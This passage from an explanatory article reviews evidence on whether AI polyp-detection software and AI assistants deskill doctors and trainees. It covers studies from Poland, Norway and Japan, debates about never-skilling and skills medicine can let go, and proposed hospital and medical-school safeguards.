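The researchers who ran the Polish study call it hypothesis-generating in their reply to the letters, and say the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The outcome this time was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) and judged it to be at least 5 mm across. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

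| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues expected the gain to last, but after adjustment they found no significant difference between the first phase and the last. The table shows a rise of 4.4 points, but the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the average. Three of the other doctors did 25 or fewer in that phase.

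The experienced doctors showed no significant change after the software was removed. The confidence interval for their odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, so their detection rate might still have fallen by up to about 5 percentage points. A fall in the odds as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely on this measure.

The two studies may not contradict each other. The doctors in Poland still had the software on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have shown a drop in detection limited to those polyps.

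Okumura and colleagues ran a longer study in Japan. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with detection software and some without. Doctors who already had a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving when they worked without the software. Those with lower rates neither improved nor declined.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents this as robust evidence against deskilling, but acknowledges that the study had only one centre and no beginners, and that its team included developers of the software. It also states that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced. More fundamentally, doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. The study had no group that never used the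 software, so nobody can tell whether the doctors who improved did so because of it or would have improved faster without it.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (February 2026) disputes the reassuring interpretation on other grounds. In Okumura and colleagues' data, doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without the software, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. This is a possible harm while the software is on, and it does not show that the doctors had lost any unaided skill.

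### Trainees who never learn, or learn the wrong thing

The less experienced Norwegian doctors provide the closest thing to a hospital test of never-skilling. Trainees are expected to improve, but after adjustment these doctors' detection was neither better nor worse in the last phase than in the first, about 17 months earlier. This could be a sign of never-skilling, but only if similar doctors without the software would have improved over that time. The study had no such comparison group. Its least experienced doctors had also already done 100 colonoscopies, so they had learned the basics without the software.

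A randomised trial outside medicine gives clearer evidence of the mechanism. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code. The trial measured only what people learned from one task, so it doesn't show what happens over years of training.

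Evidence about medical students is weaker and inconsistent. In *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026) cite a study by Ejaz and colleagues in which people who often used AI rated their own critical thinking slightly lower. They also cite a review by Tay and colleagues that concluded, with very low certainty, that teaching with AI may improve clinical reasoning. Another review by Alhur and colleagues found null, mixed and negative results, particularly when students used AI without structured guidance. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez worry about students' reasoning but say none of this is direct evidence that AI makes it decline.

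There is even less evidence for mis-skilling. Misleading explanations made Teng and colleagues' students less accurate, but only on questions they answered with the explanations in front of them. To demonstrate mis-skilling, researchers would have to show that trainees keep making the model's particular mistakes on new cases without the model. The students who trained on annotated lung scans did later miss more cancers, but they could have become stricter about calling something cancer without copying any of the model's mistakes.

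### Do trainees need the struggle?

In May 2026, Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Daniel West published an opinion article in JAMA subtitled "No Struggle, No Mastery". According to the summary in the blog post *No Struggle, No Doctor* (2026), AI has moved beyond paperwork and now interprets findings, proposes diagnoses and suggests treatments. Trainees who leave that thinking to AI may become doctors who confidently accept its suggestions but have much less judgement of their own.

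Suppose a first-year resident admits a breathless patient at night. Without a model, she decides which findings matter, commits to a diagnosis and learns the next morning that she overlooked a blood clot in the lung. If a model had suggested the clot within seconds, the patient would have been better off, and the resident would have appeared more competent than she is. But on this argument, she would also have missed the experience that would have made her think of a clot next time.

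Gajos and Mamykina's experiments with meals partly support this. People learned when the AI left them to work out the answer, but answering first helped only if they were then told whether they had been right and why. So working out a diagnosis herself may do little for the resident if she never finds out what was wrong with her patient.

Graham McMahon, who heads ACCME, the American body that accredits continuing medical education, made a related argument in JAMA the same month. According to ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026), he sees promise in advice that teaches doctors while they treat a patient, but warns of an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. He thinks fluent, well-organised AI output strengthens the illusion. This would be a particular risk with explanations, since a trainee who has just read a clear account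 of a diagnosis may mistake the model's reasoning for her own.

### Skills that medicine can let go

Other doctors think that some loss of skill is acceptable. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio. He used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that the big question about the Polish result is whether it matters. Nobody minds that few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs as their predecessors did before the stethoscope.

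In both examples, the new tool removed most of the need for the old skill. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that AI is different because it needs human supervision throughout its use. Developers train a model on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as conditions change. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas herself would have trouble noticing that the software has begun to miss them.

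Detection software also leaves part of the search to the doctor, because it can only mark a growth that appears on camera. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out, in a letter published beside van de Sande and colleagues', that current devices do not warn the doctor when she inspects the bowel too quickly or incompletely. A doctor who trained with AI might also have to work without it. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez note that hospitals in poorer or rural areas may not have reliable internet or devices.

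Chehade's argument is stronger for skills that contribute little to supervision. A hospital could reasonably let its doctors forget how to calculate a risk score by hand, for example, as long as they can still tell when the result makes no sense.

### What hospitals and medical schools are trying

Lenharo reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. At Banner Health, an American hospital group, every AI tool is reviewed before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely, though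 Levartovsky and Kopylov caution that such guidance rests on little evidence.

The most common proposal is regular practice with the software off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it during routine work or in simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees, together with structured tests of competence. Airline pilots, who often fly on autopilot, similarly have special training to maintain their manual skills.

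The Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without the software. If the software caused the fall in detection, working without it some of the time did not prevent that fall. Practice sessions without the software might still work if doctors treated them as practice and found out afterwards what they had missed, which does not happen on ordinary days without it.

Medical schools could also have students analyse a case, list possible diagnoses and justify them before they see the AI's answer, then compare the two. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, who propose this, describe the expected benefits as conceptual, not established. Experiments have tested the order of work, but not the whole scheme. In trials by Everett and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, doctors were about equally accurate whether they reasoned first or consulted the AI first. Neither trial measured what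 the doctors retained.

Explanations are also among the suggested remedies. Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI as something future studies could try against deskilling, and van de Sande and colleagues want software to show its uncertainty and the visual basis for each box. A doctor who could see why the software had marked a fold of bowel might keep using her own judgement, or she might have one more reason to accept the box. Mori told Lenharo in June 2026 that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

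Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, to notice any decline. This is practical for a department, but much less so for one doctor over a short period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 diagnostic colonoscopies each in the three months before the software arrived. With so few, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could score from about 14% to 42% by chance, so a fall of 6 points could not be distinguished from chance.
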